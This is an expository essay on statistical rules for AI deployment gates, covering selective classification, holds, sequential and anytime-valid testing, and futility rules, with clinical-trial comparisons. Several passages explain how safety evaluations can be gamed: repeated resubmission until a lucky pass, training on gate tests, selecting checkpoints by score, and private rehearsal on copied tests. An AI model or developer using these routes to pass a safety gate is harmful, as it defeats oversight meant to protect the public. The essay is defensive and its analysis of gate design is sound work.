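Selective classification avoids the comparison by fixing an acceptable error rate and answering as many cases as that rate allows. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed the trade-off between two quantities. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell$ be the loss from its answer. Then:

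$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)] \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{E[\ell \cdot g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer, and risk is the average loss among those answers. A classifier can avoid all errors by answering nothing, so a low error rate means little unless the coverage is also known.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) extended the method to deep networks. They ranked labelled examples by the network's confidence and searched for a cut-off above which the error rate would almost certainly stay under a chosen target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their network was right 93.5% of the time when it had to answer every case. With errors limited to 1%, it could still answer 78% of cases. On the much harder ImageNet, the network answered almost 60% of cases, with a 99.9% probability guarantee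 that the right label would be missing from its five best guesses at most 2% of the time.

These guarantees hold whatever confidence score the engineers choose, but a score that ranks errors badly makes the classifier abstain far more often. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested language models that check their own answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, one model could answer 46.3% of the questions at a 10% error rate when it checked itself, compared with 0.9% when it used a simpler confidence score. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the gain was modest and another simple score did better. The abstention rule in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) left almost everything unanswered on one of the paper's data sets.

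Judging a deployment gate's record requires both its coverage (the share of models it releases) and the error rate among those releases. A developer with no false passes may have excellent tests, or it may have released hardly anything. If it has never held a model back, it has full coverage, and the error rate among its releases deserves a much closer look.

### How software gates treat missing evidence

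Several groups proposed automated release gates for AI software in 2026. Most of these gates cover business tools such as customer-support agents, where a bad release costs money and can usually be reversed, so their thresholds would not suit a model that might help with a cyberattack. But each gate needs an explicit rule for what happens when evidence is missing, and frontier developers' safety frameworks often lack one.

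*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) sets the strictest rules for missing evidence. Its gate, for systems that answer questions from a company's documents, can promote a version, send it to manual review, block it, or declare it not evaluable. A missing measurement can never lead to promotion. If the language model that grades the answers returns a malformed score, the gate marks that check as failed and sends the case to a person, rather than recording a zero that nobody could later distinguish from a terrible result.

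The gate is much more lenient when its evidence is merely weak. It calculates the probability that a new version is worse than the old one by more than 3 percentage points, and by default it promotes the version if that probability is below 50%. Zeloni and colleagues simulated candidates that were 5 points worse. With 200 test cases and a stricter limit of 40%, the gate promoted 22% of them, sent 42% to review and blocked 36%. A naive comparison of pass rates promoted 29%. Under the stricter limit, 24% of the candidates that had not changed at all also went to review or were blocked. Across all sample sizes, the default limit promoted 30% to 44% of the worse candidates, about as many as the naive comparison did.

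Under the three-zone rule, a 40% limit makes sense only if a review is two-fifths as bad as an unsafe promotion. Zeloni and colleagues describe the actual downsides as a consultant's time for a review and a production incident for an unsafe promotion, which suggests a much lower limit. The comparison is rough because a small drop in quality won't always cause an incident, but working out the trade-off a threshold implies is a useful check on any gate.

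*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses confidence intervals instead. An agent passes if the whole interval for its success rate is above the required level, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise "inconclusive". For example, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs, against a requirement of 85%, is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and passes after 200. Inconclusive results are common when tests are expensive. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario for typical automated pipelines. With 30 runs and the same 85% requirement, an agent would pass only with a perfect score, and 22 to 29 successes would be inconclusive.

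How a gate handles inconclusive results therefore matters more than its pass mark. Bhardwaj sends them to manual review rather than blocking them, reasoning that teams may want to accept them with human oversight. Teams can also configure the software to treat the verdict as only a warning. This is reasonable for a tool that a company can roll back in minutes. At a frontier developer, it would let a reviewer approve a release after an inconclusive result without any new evidence, which defeats the purpose of a hold.

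A middle category can also capture mediocre performance rather than uncertainty, and only uncertainty is a reason to wait for more evidence. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that approves agents that pass at least 95% of simulated tests, rejects those that pass less than 80%, and requires an authorised person's approval for the rest. An agent that passes 90% of 10,000 tests falls into the middle category, although its pass rate is known precisely. An agent that passes 19 out of 20 is approved automatically, even though its true pass rate could easily be 80%.

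Averages cause a different problem, because a good score in one area can hide a disqualifying one in another. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) combines four scores for behaviour, context, compliance and governance, but a single "hard block", such as a critical safety failure, caps the total below the level for release. Missing evidence in a required area has the same effect. The principle is sound, but the published experiment hardly tests it. All six configurations that triggered a hard block already had averages below the cap, so the cap changed none of their scores. A hard block also helps only if somebody has listed the right failure in advance, as the case of one healthcare agent shows. It scored only 52 for behaviour but above 90 in the other three areas. No hard block applied, so its average of 80 earned it the label "ready with caveats", and it then failed the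 separate test that decided the outcome.

There is also disagreement about whether missing evidence should lead to a hold or a refusal. *Bounded Loops* (2026) lets a gate report that it can't judge only if someone has called it incorrectly or a required reference file is missing or unreadable. An empty submission should not get this softer verdict, because "there was nothing to check" counts as an answer. This rule removes the incentive, under more forgiving gates, for a team that expects a bad result to skip the test. However, a refusal for missing evidence looks the same in the records as a refusal for dangerous behaviour, a confusion that Zeloni and colleagues wanted to avoid. A hold that becomes a refusal if the evidence doesn't arrive would address both problems.

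### Where the analogy breaks

A classifier that can abstain handles thousands of cases, so engineers can check its probabilities against the outcomes. For instance, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers, to set a cut-off that limits the error rate among the answers the model gives. No developer has a calibration set of past releases. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 150 releases with an estimated $p$ of 2%, none of them unsafe, to check that such models are unsafe no more than 2% of the time. At one release a month, that would take more than 12 years. The method's guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the old ones, and models released that far apart would have little in common.

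The value of $p$ is therefore a judgement, and informed people will disagree about it. This undermines the claim that Chow's rule is optimal, because *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. People can also dispute the costs, and a company that counts only its own losses will set the cost of a false pass below 100.

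One response is to average the estimates, but this can hide one assessor's much higher estimate. If four of five equally credible assessors put $p$ at 0.5% and the fifth puts it at 7%, the average is 1.8% and the developer ships, even though the fifth may have noticed something that the other four missed.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a strategy better suited to disagreement. Their classifier considers every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only when all of them give the same answer. If the true hypothesis is among them, the classifier never makes a mistake, and no other error-free strategy can answer more cases. A developer using this strategy would release the model only if every credible estimate of $p$ were below 2%, refuse only if every one were above 80%, and otherwise hold. Given the estimates of the five assessors above, the developer would hold.

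A unanimity rule could let one stubborn pessimist keep any model on hold forever. Similarly, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the strategy can end up rejecting everything when the set of possible hypotheses is infinite. Their classifier reduces this problem partly by discarding hypotheses that conflict with the data, and a developer could do something similar by asking each assessor what result would change their estimate. If an assessor can't name one, the developer has a fair reason to give the estimate less weight, because evidence couldn't correct it. The developer should ask the optimists the same question. Unanimity is also weaker evidence when all the assessors work on the same team and rely on the same tests.

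So a developer can't use Chow's rule to certify a release decision, because nobody can verify the number it depends on. Comparing the losses is still a reason to treat a hold as a separate outcome, and not to turn it into a release when waiting becomes unpleasant. The comparison also shows how demanding a gate should be when the stakes are high. If the loss from a false pass is 10,000 instead of 100, the developer should ship only when $p$ is below 0.02%, and few tests could justify so much confidence. A gate for catastrophic risks will therefore hold often, and what happens during a hold becomes an important part of its design.

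### What has to follow a hold

US drug regulation has a well-developed version of the hold. The FDA can place a trial on clinical hold, which stops the company running it from giving the experimental drug to new patients and usually to existing ones. For early-stage trials, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) lists "unreasonable and significant risk" as one ground for a hold and insufficient information to assess the risks as another, so the FDA doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous.

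According to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), the director of the responsible FDA division typically orders a clinical hold, and the FDA sends a detailed explanation within 30 days. The company has to address every deficiency the FDA lists. The FDA then has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it, and the trial can't resume until the FDA gives notice. If the problems remain unresolved for more than a year, the application may become inactive, and under the current Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA may terminate it after five years of inactive status.

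A hold on an AI model needs an owner, a list of missing evidence and an expiry date. The owner is a named person who has to obtain the evidence and report on it. Without an owner, the work will probably fall to the staff who most want to launch.

The list should state which results would lead to release and which to refusal. "More red-teaming" is too vague, because any amount of it could count as enough. A useful entry might require 3,000 independent jailbreak attempts against all the safeguards together, with release possible only if none succeeds. The list also has to distinguish between kinds of gap, because running one test many more times won't replace missing logs from a different safety test. The gate in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), for example, has separate holds for incomplete records, records that don't link up, behaviour that the testers couldn't observe, and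 ambiguous results. Only ambiguous results can trigger a request for repeat tests, and only while there is budget left.

When a hold reaches its expiry date, the decision-maker should release the model, refuse it, or renew the hold with a new list and a new date. The decision-maker should ignore the time already lost and weigh what would be lost by waiting a few more weeks against what the developer could still learn in that time. If nobody acts, the hold should become a refusal. AI developers would need a much shorter limit than the FDA's, perhaps weeks or a few months, because a model can become outdated within a year.

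## How can a gate stay strict when a model is tested again and again?

A hold usually ends with another test, and every test gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a gate passes 5% of unsafe models. If a developer keeps resubmitting the same unsafe model on newly drawn tests and releases it the first time it passes, the chance of a release within ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

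By the fourteenth attempt, the model is more likely than not to have passed. The developer could truthfully report that the model passed a test with a 5% error rate, but the report would be misleading unless it also mentioned the earlier attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent, but the problem remains. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves that if every attempt has at least a chance $c$ of a misleading pass, whatever happened before it, the chance of a false release within $T$ attempts is at least $1 - e^{-cT}$. For ten attempts with $c$ at 5%, that is at least 39%. For any $c$ above zero, a developer that never stops trying will eventually release the model.

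The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed chance of a false pass among the attempts. With ten planned attempts at 0.5% each, the total chance of a false pass stays below 5%. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, each attempt then needs 528 tests without a failure instead of 299. That is practical for automated tests, but the developer has to fix the number of attempts in advance, and each attempt makes no use of the results from earlier ones.

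### Repeated looks at the same data

A developer can instead add new results to the old ones and check after each batch whether the total is good enough. Clinical researchers have long done this with patients, and Armitage, McPherson and Rowe analysed the statistical problem in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments would wrongly find a difference if researchers tested for one at the usual 5% level at every look:

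| Looks at the data | False positives at 5% per look | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | None |

If a gate presumes that a model is not safe enough, a false positive means passing a model that should have failed. Checking the results five times as data accumulate leads to a false pass 14% of the time, compared with 23% for five separate attempts, because each check reuses the earlier data.

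People who do this often don't feel they are cheating. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant. The paper also quotes the researcher who led a well-known study of "power posing" and later disavowed its conclusion. Her team had checked the effect after every few subjects, and at the time "it seemed like saving money". A safety team with an expensive test and a launch date could justify the practice in the same way.

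Pocock's solution is to use the stricter significance level in the right-hand column at every look. He applied it to a lymphoma trial with five looks. At the last look, tumours had responded in 53% of patients on one drug combination and 34% on the other. The difference was significant at the 5% level but not at the required 1.58% level, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. A deployment gate that followed the same rule would hold the model after such a result.

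O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. For five looks at the data, the required significance levels are roughly 0.0005%, 0.12%, 0.9%, 2.3% and 4.1%. This suits a deployment gate better than Pocock's constant level, since early results come from few tests and fluctuate the most. The final look is also only slightly stricter than a single test at the ordinary 5% level.

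Both boundaries depend on a fixed schedule, which the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial showed to be awkward. Its monitoring board had planned seven looks and stopped the trial after the sixth, almost a year early, because the drug was saving lives. Critics then asked what would have happened to the boundary if the board had wanted an extra meeting. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, solved this with error spending. Researchers fix in advance how much of the total error $\alpha$ they may have used by the time they have collected a fraction $t$ of the planned data. One such function, which behaves much like Pocock's boundary, is

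$$\alpha(t) = \alpha \ln\left(1 + (e-1)t\right)$$

A function that imitates Pocock's boundary uses 62% of the error allowance by the halfway point, while one that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's uses only about 11%. An unscheduled check can use only the allowance that has built up since the last check, so extra checks don't increase the total allowance.

The method assumes that nobody times the looks to exploit a lucky streak. DeMets and Lan (1994) report in *Interim Analysis* that deliberate abuse can double the error rate in the worst case, though the increase is much smaller with the usual spending functions. A bigger difficulty for AI developers is that $t$ is a fraction of a planned total, which a team doesn't have if it keeps adding tests until its model passes.

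### Evidence that allows any stopping time

Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that needs no fixed sample size, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. It compares how well two claims predict each result. Suppose a developer presumes that a model fails at least 1% of the time and hopes to show that the rate is closer to 0.1%. The evidence $E$ against the presumption starts at 1. After each test, the developer multiplies it by the probability of the result at a 0.1% failure rate, divided by its probability at 1%:

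$$\text{clean test: } \frac{0.999}{0.99} \approx 1.009 \qquad \text{failure: } \frac{0.001}{0.01} = 0.1$$

The model passes if $E$ ever reaches 20. To see why 20 is enough, think of $E$ as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the model is safer than presumed. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is $0.99 \times 1.0091 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. In either case, no strategy for when to quit can raise the gambler's expected money above 1. But if the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, quitting at that point would yield more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ on average, which is impossible. The general result is Ville's inequality:

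$$P(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha$$

The words "for some $n$" mean that the 5% covers every moment at which the developer might look, so the developer can check after every test and stop or continue for any reason. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. $E$ is an e-value, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the presumption being tested.

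In this example, $E$ reaches 20 after 332 clean tests. One failure divides $E$ by ten, and making up for it takes about 254 more clean tests. A developer that runs a single fixed batch needs only 299 clean tests, but that batch can't pass if it contains a failure. The anytime-valid test therefore needs about 11% more tests when there are no failures, but it lets the developer keep testing after a failure without invalidating the result.

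The choice of 0.1% as the hoped-for rate also matters. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes after about 445 tests on average. A model that fails 0.5% of the time also meets the 1% limit, but it has only about a 51% chance of ever passing, because its failures reduce the evidence faster than its clean tests add to it. Developers can reduce these false blocks by dividing the gambler's initial stake among several hoped-for rates, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. The best models then usually need slightly more tests to pass.

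The guarantee holds only if the developer keeps the whole record. Resetting $E$ to 1 after a failure starts a new attempt with a new 5% chance of a false pass, and ten resets bring back the original problem. A gate that used only this test could release a model or keep testing it, but never refuse it, so it needs a separate rule for ending the attempt. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the test is equivalent to Wald's test without the lower limit at which a tester would give up and accept the presumption.

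The calculation also assumes that the tests represent the uses covered by the 1% limit. Red-teamers choose each attack based on what has worked so far, so their results don't estimate an average failure rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) developed e-value tests for this situation in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. An auditor can choose cases freely and still prove that a system performs badly on some sizeable group of inputs, sometimes with as few as 20 observations. A clean audit supports only the narrower conclusion that this auditor's strategy would not have found such a group. It shows that the system is robust everywhere only if the strategy would eventually find any serious weakness, so a weak red team can't certify a model by testing for longer.

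### Trying the methods on AI systems

Cho and Sun applied an always-valid rule to a program-writing model that makes up to ten successive attempts at a task. The rule determines whether to release one program, a much smaller decision than releasing a model, but the statistical problem is the same. The rule had access to how many of 30 visible tests each program passed, while 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct.

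A high visible score can be misleading, so Cho and Sun first collected 170 wrong programs that had scored well, including 24 that had passed all 30 visible tests. The rule measures the evidence for a new program by how unusual its score would be among these wrong programs. Even a perfect score is only moderately unusual, so no single result justifies a release at the 10% error level. The rule has to accumulate evidence over several attempts until the evidence reaches 10.

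On 30 tasks that the model never solved, the always-valid rule released no programs. A rule that released a program once its score was high and stable made a false release on 23% of these tasks, and a rule based on the model's confidence did so on 77%. The always-valid rule also released programs on 77% of the 148 tasks that the model could solve, so it wasn't avoiding errors by refusing everything. But by the rule of three, no false releases in 30 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%, the same limit the theory guarantees.

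One of the unsolved tasks shows a weakness in the rule. The model's programs were all wrong, but each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Each attempt raised the evidence by about 19%, so it had reached 5.5 after all ten. Four more attempts with the same score would have taken it past 10, and the rule would have released a wrong program. Repeating the same score on the same 30 tests adds little information, but the rule counted every score in full. Cho and Sun's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that, whatever the earlier results, the next score on an unsolvable task is no more impressive than those of the collected failures. A developer that reruns a fixed test suite on a barely changed model would violate that assumption.

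They also calculated how quickly small calibration errors add up. If no single step can more than double the evidence and the assumed probabilities are off by at most 2 percentage points, their bound on false releases rises from 5% to 7.4% after 10 steps and to about 36% after 50. An always-valid rule based on an imperfect model of the evidence can therefore work for a short testing campaign but not an endless one.

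When a developer changes the safeguards but not the model, some of the old evidence remains useful. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied filters that refuse an agent's riskiest commands and let it try something else. They had a log of 7,200 sandbox episodes run without a filter and wanted to know whether either of two filters would keep harm (a violation of the sandbox's rules) to at most 25% of episodes while preserving enough successful work. They set these criteria in advance.

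| Filter | Harm according to the log alone | After targeted reruns | In live runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks something in 14% of episodes | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Decline |
| Blocks something in 41% of episodes | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The log couldn't settle either decision because it contained no examples of what the agent does after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues restored the saved state at each point where a filter would have intervened and reran the agent from there. They recorded their predictions before reading the live results, and both predictions were within the registered margin of 1.5 percentage points of those results. With the log already available, the reruns used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions, although the researchers worked out the size of that live test afterwards. If they had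 used the same log but carelessly treated every refusal as the end of the episode, they would have approved the weaker filter.

The savings disappeared when the model changed. Given the same inputs and random seeds, the old model reproduced every logged episode in the comparison, while a new model reproduced none of 99. The new model's failure rate may still have been the same, since episodes can differ in detail and be equally safe. But the old log wasn't enough to establish that, so the new model needed tests from the beginning.

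### When the model is retrained between tests

Developers usually respond to a failed test by retraining the model, and the evidence then has to start again at 1. Three hundred clean tests of version 1 are weak evidence about version 2, because training that removes one fault can introduce another. Testers can still use old results to decide where to look.

The error allowance should not start again. If a developer gives each of ten unsafe versions its own 5%, the chance that at least one of them passes is again 40%. One solution is to give the first version half of the total allowance, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many versions there are, and nobody has to predict the number. In the worked example, each further version needs about 77 more clean tests than the one before:

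| Version | Share of the error allowance | Evidence needed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 408 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 80 | 485 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 160 | 561 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 640 | 714 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 20,480 | 1,097 |

A tenth version that is much safer than the first can meet the higher standard set for it with a few hundred more tests, so that standard is less unfair than it may seem. The extra tests take little work when a program can grade them, but much more when experts have to judge each answer. A developer who relies on experts therefore has good reason not to submit a version before it is ready.

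A developer that sets a shared allowance must also decide which versions share it. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, such a rule would have had to specify whether the old model's attempts counted against the new one. If a developer can start a new allowance by renaming a model, it has no real limit. A reasonable rule is that a new version shares the rejected version's allowance if it descends from that version or if its makers used that version's results.

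Stricter thresholds don't help if the developer trains the model on the gate's own tests. Suppose a model fails 3 of 300 test prompts, and engineers train it until it handles those three correctly. It would now score perfectly whether the training fixed the underlying fault or only those three prompts, so the score can't show which happened. OpenAI's replay of earlier incidents with its long-running model has a milder form of the same problem. The company had designed new safeguards in response to those incidents, so catching them in the replay is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

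Engineers can make a test less reliable without training on it, by using its scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose they save 20 versions of an unsafe model during training and pick the one with the best score. If each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The score considered at the gate then partly reflects this selection.

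### Fresh tests, attempt logs and preregistration

The remedy for contaminated tests is to judge each version on held-out tests, which nobody has used to train or select it. Cho and Sun divided their tasks into three groups. They used one to collect convincing failures, another to choose the settings of their rule, and the last only to report results. OpenAI similarly rebuilt ExploitBench from newer flaws that Astra was less likely to have seen.

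Held-out tests become less useful each time they influence a decision. Engineers learn something even from a bare "fail", and much more from a list of failed prompts. The gate's staff can limit this by reporting only the kind of failure and drawing new tests for the next version, though engineers need some detail to fix a dangerous fault. New tests written by the same people in the same style may also reward a model for learning the style, and an unsafe model can still pass new tests by luck.

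Limiting lucky passes requires a log of every attempt, because otherwise nobody knows how much of the error allowance the developer has used. The log should include abandoned runs, early looks at partial results and comparisons between saved versions, since each gives the developer a chance to keep a lucky result. It will miss attempts that staff don't report. For example, a team can build its own copy of the gate's tests, practise privately and submit only once. Automatic logging on the servers that run the tests would catch some of this, but not practice on similar questions elsewhere. The log also doesn't show how much the engineers learned from each attempt.

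Preregistration means writing down the criteria before seeing any results. For a gate, these include what counts as a failure, the maximum failure rate, the total error allowance, how model versions share that allowance, and what happens to runs that crash. Medical researchers reached the same conclusion decades ago. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts that McPherson wanted trial protocols to fix the number and timing of looks at the data. Zhao and colleagues recommend declaring the decision rule early because a developer could otherwise choose a definition of loss or a margin that favours approval.

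A preregistered criterion can still be a bad one. xAI's limit of 1 in 2 on dishonest answers would be just as lax if the company had registered it years in advance. Engineers who know the criteria can also optimize for them, which is dangerous if the criteria measure safety poorly. Some changes to a registered plan are legitimate, such as fixing a grading program that has been marking dangerous answers as safe. The developer should then publish both the original and corrected results, and treat a pass that depends on the correction as provisional until the model passes a new test.

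## When should a developer stop trying to pass?

Strict criteria, fresh tests and a log of attempts make it harder for an unsafe model to pass by luck, but a developer still has to decide when to give up. Clinical trial researchers face a similar decision when early results disappoint, and many settle it beforehand with a futility rule, which ends a trial once success becomes too unlikely.

One reason to stop is ethical. Gallo and Roychoudhury (2023), in *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab*, argue that it's unfair to ask patients to keep taking an experimental drug whose risks are still unknown once the data show that it isn't viable. Stopping also frees money for better drugs, and companies may be more willing to start a long trial if they don't have to finish it.

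Stopping for futility means stopping because success is unlikely, and it requires no sign of harm. *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) notes that a trial's monitoring board, an independent committee that sees the interim data, will promptly stop a trial of a clearly harmful drug whether or not the trial has a futility rule. A developer needs a rule for futility and a rule for harm. If a model attacks the computers that host its tests, the testers should shut it down without first working out its chance of passing.

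A trial can also be futile because it can't answer its question. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) describes a COVID-19 trial whose researchers expected 4% to 8% of untreated patients to die or have a serious complication such as a stroke. After 558 patients had started treatment, only five across all four groups had died or had such a complication, and the researchers stopped the trial because they could no longer learn whether the drugs worked. An HIV vaccine trial, by contrast, reliably showed that the vaccine didn't work. A developer should redesign tests that can't settle the question, but should think about refusing to release a model that keeps failing good tests.

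### Conditional power

Futility rules often use conditional power, the chance that a trial will end in success given its results so far and an assumption about the rest. Lan, Simon and Halperin built a stopping rule on this idea in 1982, and Lan and Wittes simplified the calculation in 1988. For a trial that succeeds if its final test statistic exceeds 1.96, the formula is

$$CP = \Phi\left(\frac{Z_t\sqrt{t} + \theta(1-t) - 1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

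Here $t$ is the fraction of the data collected, and $Z_t$ is the test statistic so far, which is zero if the drug and the placebo have done equally well. The calculation assumes a strength for the drug, and $\theta$ is the average final statistic that a drug of that strength would produce. The term $Z_t\sqrt{t}$ is the part of the final statistic that comes from the data already collected, and $\theta(1-t)$ is the amount the remaining data is expected to add. Dividing by $\sqrt{1-t}$ accounts for how much chance could still change the result, and $\Phi$ converts this to a probability.

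Suppose a trial is halfway through with a test statistic of 0.5, so the first half has contributed about 0.35 to the total. If the current trend continues, the second half will add another 0.35, for an expected total of about 0.71, and the chance of success is about 4%. But suppose the researchers designed the trial to have 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of success if the drug works as well as they hoped. If it does work that well, $\theta$ is 3.24 and the second half should add 1.62. The expected total is then just above 1.96, and the chance of success is about 51%.

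The design assumption is optimistic, since the data so far are evidence against it, but the current trend is noisy, especially early on. Ortega-Villa and colleagues recommend using the design assumption for the main calculation. Suppose a trial would normally miss an effective drug 10% of the time. If researchers stop whenever conditional power under the design assumption falls below 20%, that figure rises to at most 12.5%, however often they check. If they use the current trend instead, checking six times raises it to 31%.

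In the LUME-Lung 2 trial of a lung cancer drug, conditional power based on the current trend was 10% just before the halfway point, and the monitoring board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. When the researchers analysed the final data in 2012, they found a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0435). Under the design assumption, conditional power would have been 62% when the board made its recommendation. The choice of assumption may not explain the whole reversal, because the interim analysis used local doctors' judgements of whether the cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central review.

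Predictive power is a Bayesian compromise that averages the conditional power over many values of $\theta$, giving more weight to those that fit both the data and the researchers' prior beliefs. The result therefore depends on the choice of prior. In the halfway example, predictive power is about 11% if researchers start with no preference among values of $\theta$, and about 31% if they start out fairly confident in the design assumption (a prior centred on 3.24 with a standard deviation of 1).

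A threshold such as 20% therefore means little by itself. *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022) gives an example of a sensible stopping boundary for a trial's halfway point. A result exactly on that boundary has a conditional power of 65% under the design assumption and 1.5% under the current trend, and a predictive power of 6%.

### A gate with 600 tests

Suppose a gate passes a model that fails at most 2 of 600 tests. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% would pass about 88% of the time. After 200 tests, the model has failed twice, so it has to pass all of the remaining 400. If its true failure rate is 1%, as the results so far suggest, its chance is

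$$0.99^{400} \approx 2\%$$

If the rate is 0.2%, as its engineers had hoped, the chance is

$$0.998^{400} \approx 45\%$$

With a threshold of 20%, testing stops under the first assumption and continues under the second. The developer has to choose the assumption before testing starts, because anyone choosing it after seeing the two failures could decide whether testing stops.

Predictive power still depends on what the developer believed before testing. If the developer initially considered the two failure rates equally likely, the chance of passing is now about 9%. If it was initially 90% confident in the lower rate, the chance is about 29%, and testing continues.

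The choice also affects how the gate performs overall. The table compares several rules, assuming that the developer recalculates the chance of passing after every failure:

| Futility rule | When it ends testing before a third failure | Passes at a 0.2% failure rate | Passes at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 88% | 6.1% |
| Assume 0.2%; stop below 20% | Never | 88% | 6.1% |
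| Assume 0.2%; stop below 50% | Second failure within 253 tests | 84% | 5.3% |
| Assume the observed rate; stop below 20% | First failure within 150 tests, or second within 332 | 67% | 3.4% |

A futility rule can be useless if it assumes too low a failure rate. If the developer assumes a rate of 0.2%, even a model that fails its first two tests has a 30% chance of passing the other 598, so a 20% threshold never stops testing early. Using the observed rate instead can stop testing too soon, because one early failure can make a model look much worse than it is. Of models with a true failure rate of 0.2%, 26% would fail at least once in the first 150 tests.

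Ortega-Villa and colleagues also describe reverse conditional power, which requires no assumption about the true failure rate. The developer considers a model that only just passes, with exactly 2 failures in 600 tests, and calculates the probability that both failures would occur in the first 200. This probability is about 11%. One version of the rule stops testing if it is 2.5% or less, so testing would continue here. The developer still has to choose the threshold in advance, but its optimism about the model can't affect the result.

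### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility rule slightly reduces false positives, because it ends some trials that would have succeeded by luck. In the table, assuming a 0.2% rate and stopping below 50% cuts the chance of passing a model with a 1% failure rate from 6.1% to 5.3%. A developer could use this gain to make the pass mark a little easier, but the futility rule would then be binding, meaning that the promised error rate would hold only if the developer obeyed it. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement* explains that when researchers overrule a binding futility boundary and continue the trial, false positives become more likely than planned.

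With a non-binding futility rule, statisticians set the criterion for success as if the rule didn't exist, so ignoring it can't push false positives above the planned limit. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, generally recommends this approach because a decision to stop usually depends on more than one calculation, for example on safety data or other measures of whether the drug works. Ortega-Villa and colleagues add that people usually treat futility rules as even less binding than the rules for declaring success.

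A gate should use the same arithmetic, so that its limit on false passes still holds if the developer ignores the futility rule. But a rule that a developer can easily ignore does little to make a refusal credible. In a clinical trial, an independent board can consider all the evidence before deciding whether to follow the rule, but at an AI company that decision may belong to someone responsible for the launch. A developer could keep some flexibility by treating a result that reaches the threshold as a refusal unless someone outside the product team gives written reasons to continue. Those reasons should identify something the calculation missed, such as a faulty grading program.

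### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, shows how a futility rule and its reversal can both go wrong. In 2015, Biogen started two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which compared two doses of the drug with a placebo over 78 weeks in a total of 3,285 patients.

The plan included one futility check, after about half the patients had reached the end of the 78 weeks. Statisticians would calculate each trial's conditional power by assuming that the drug's future effect would match its average effect across both trials so far. Below 20%, a trial could stop. Averaging made sense if the drug worked equally well in both, because the combined estimate would be more precise. The figures that Gallo and Roychoudhury report show that the two trials had diverged:

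| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline on the high dose compared with placebo, at the futility check | 18% less | 15% more |
| Conditional power using the combined effect | 12% | 0% |
| Conditional power using each trial's own effect | 59% | 0% |
| Decline on the high dose compared with placebo, with data up to March 2019 | 22% less | 2% more |

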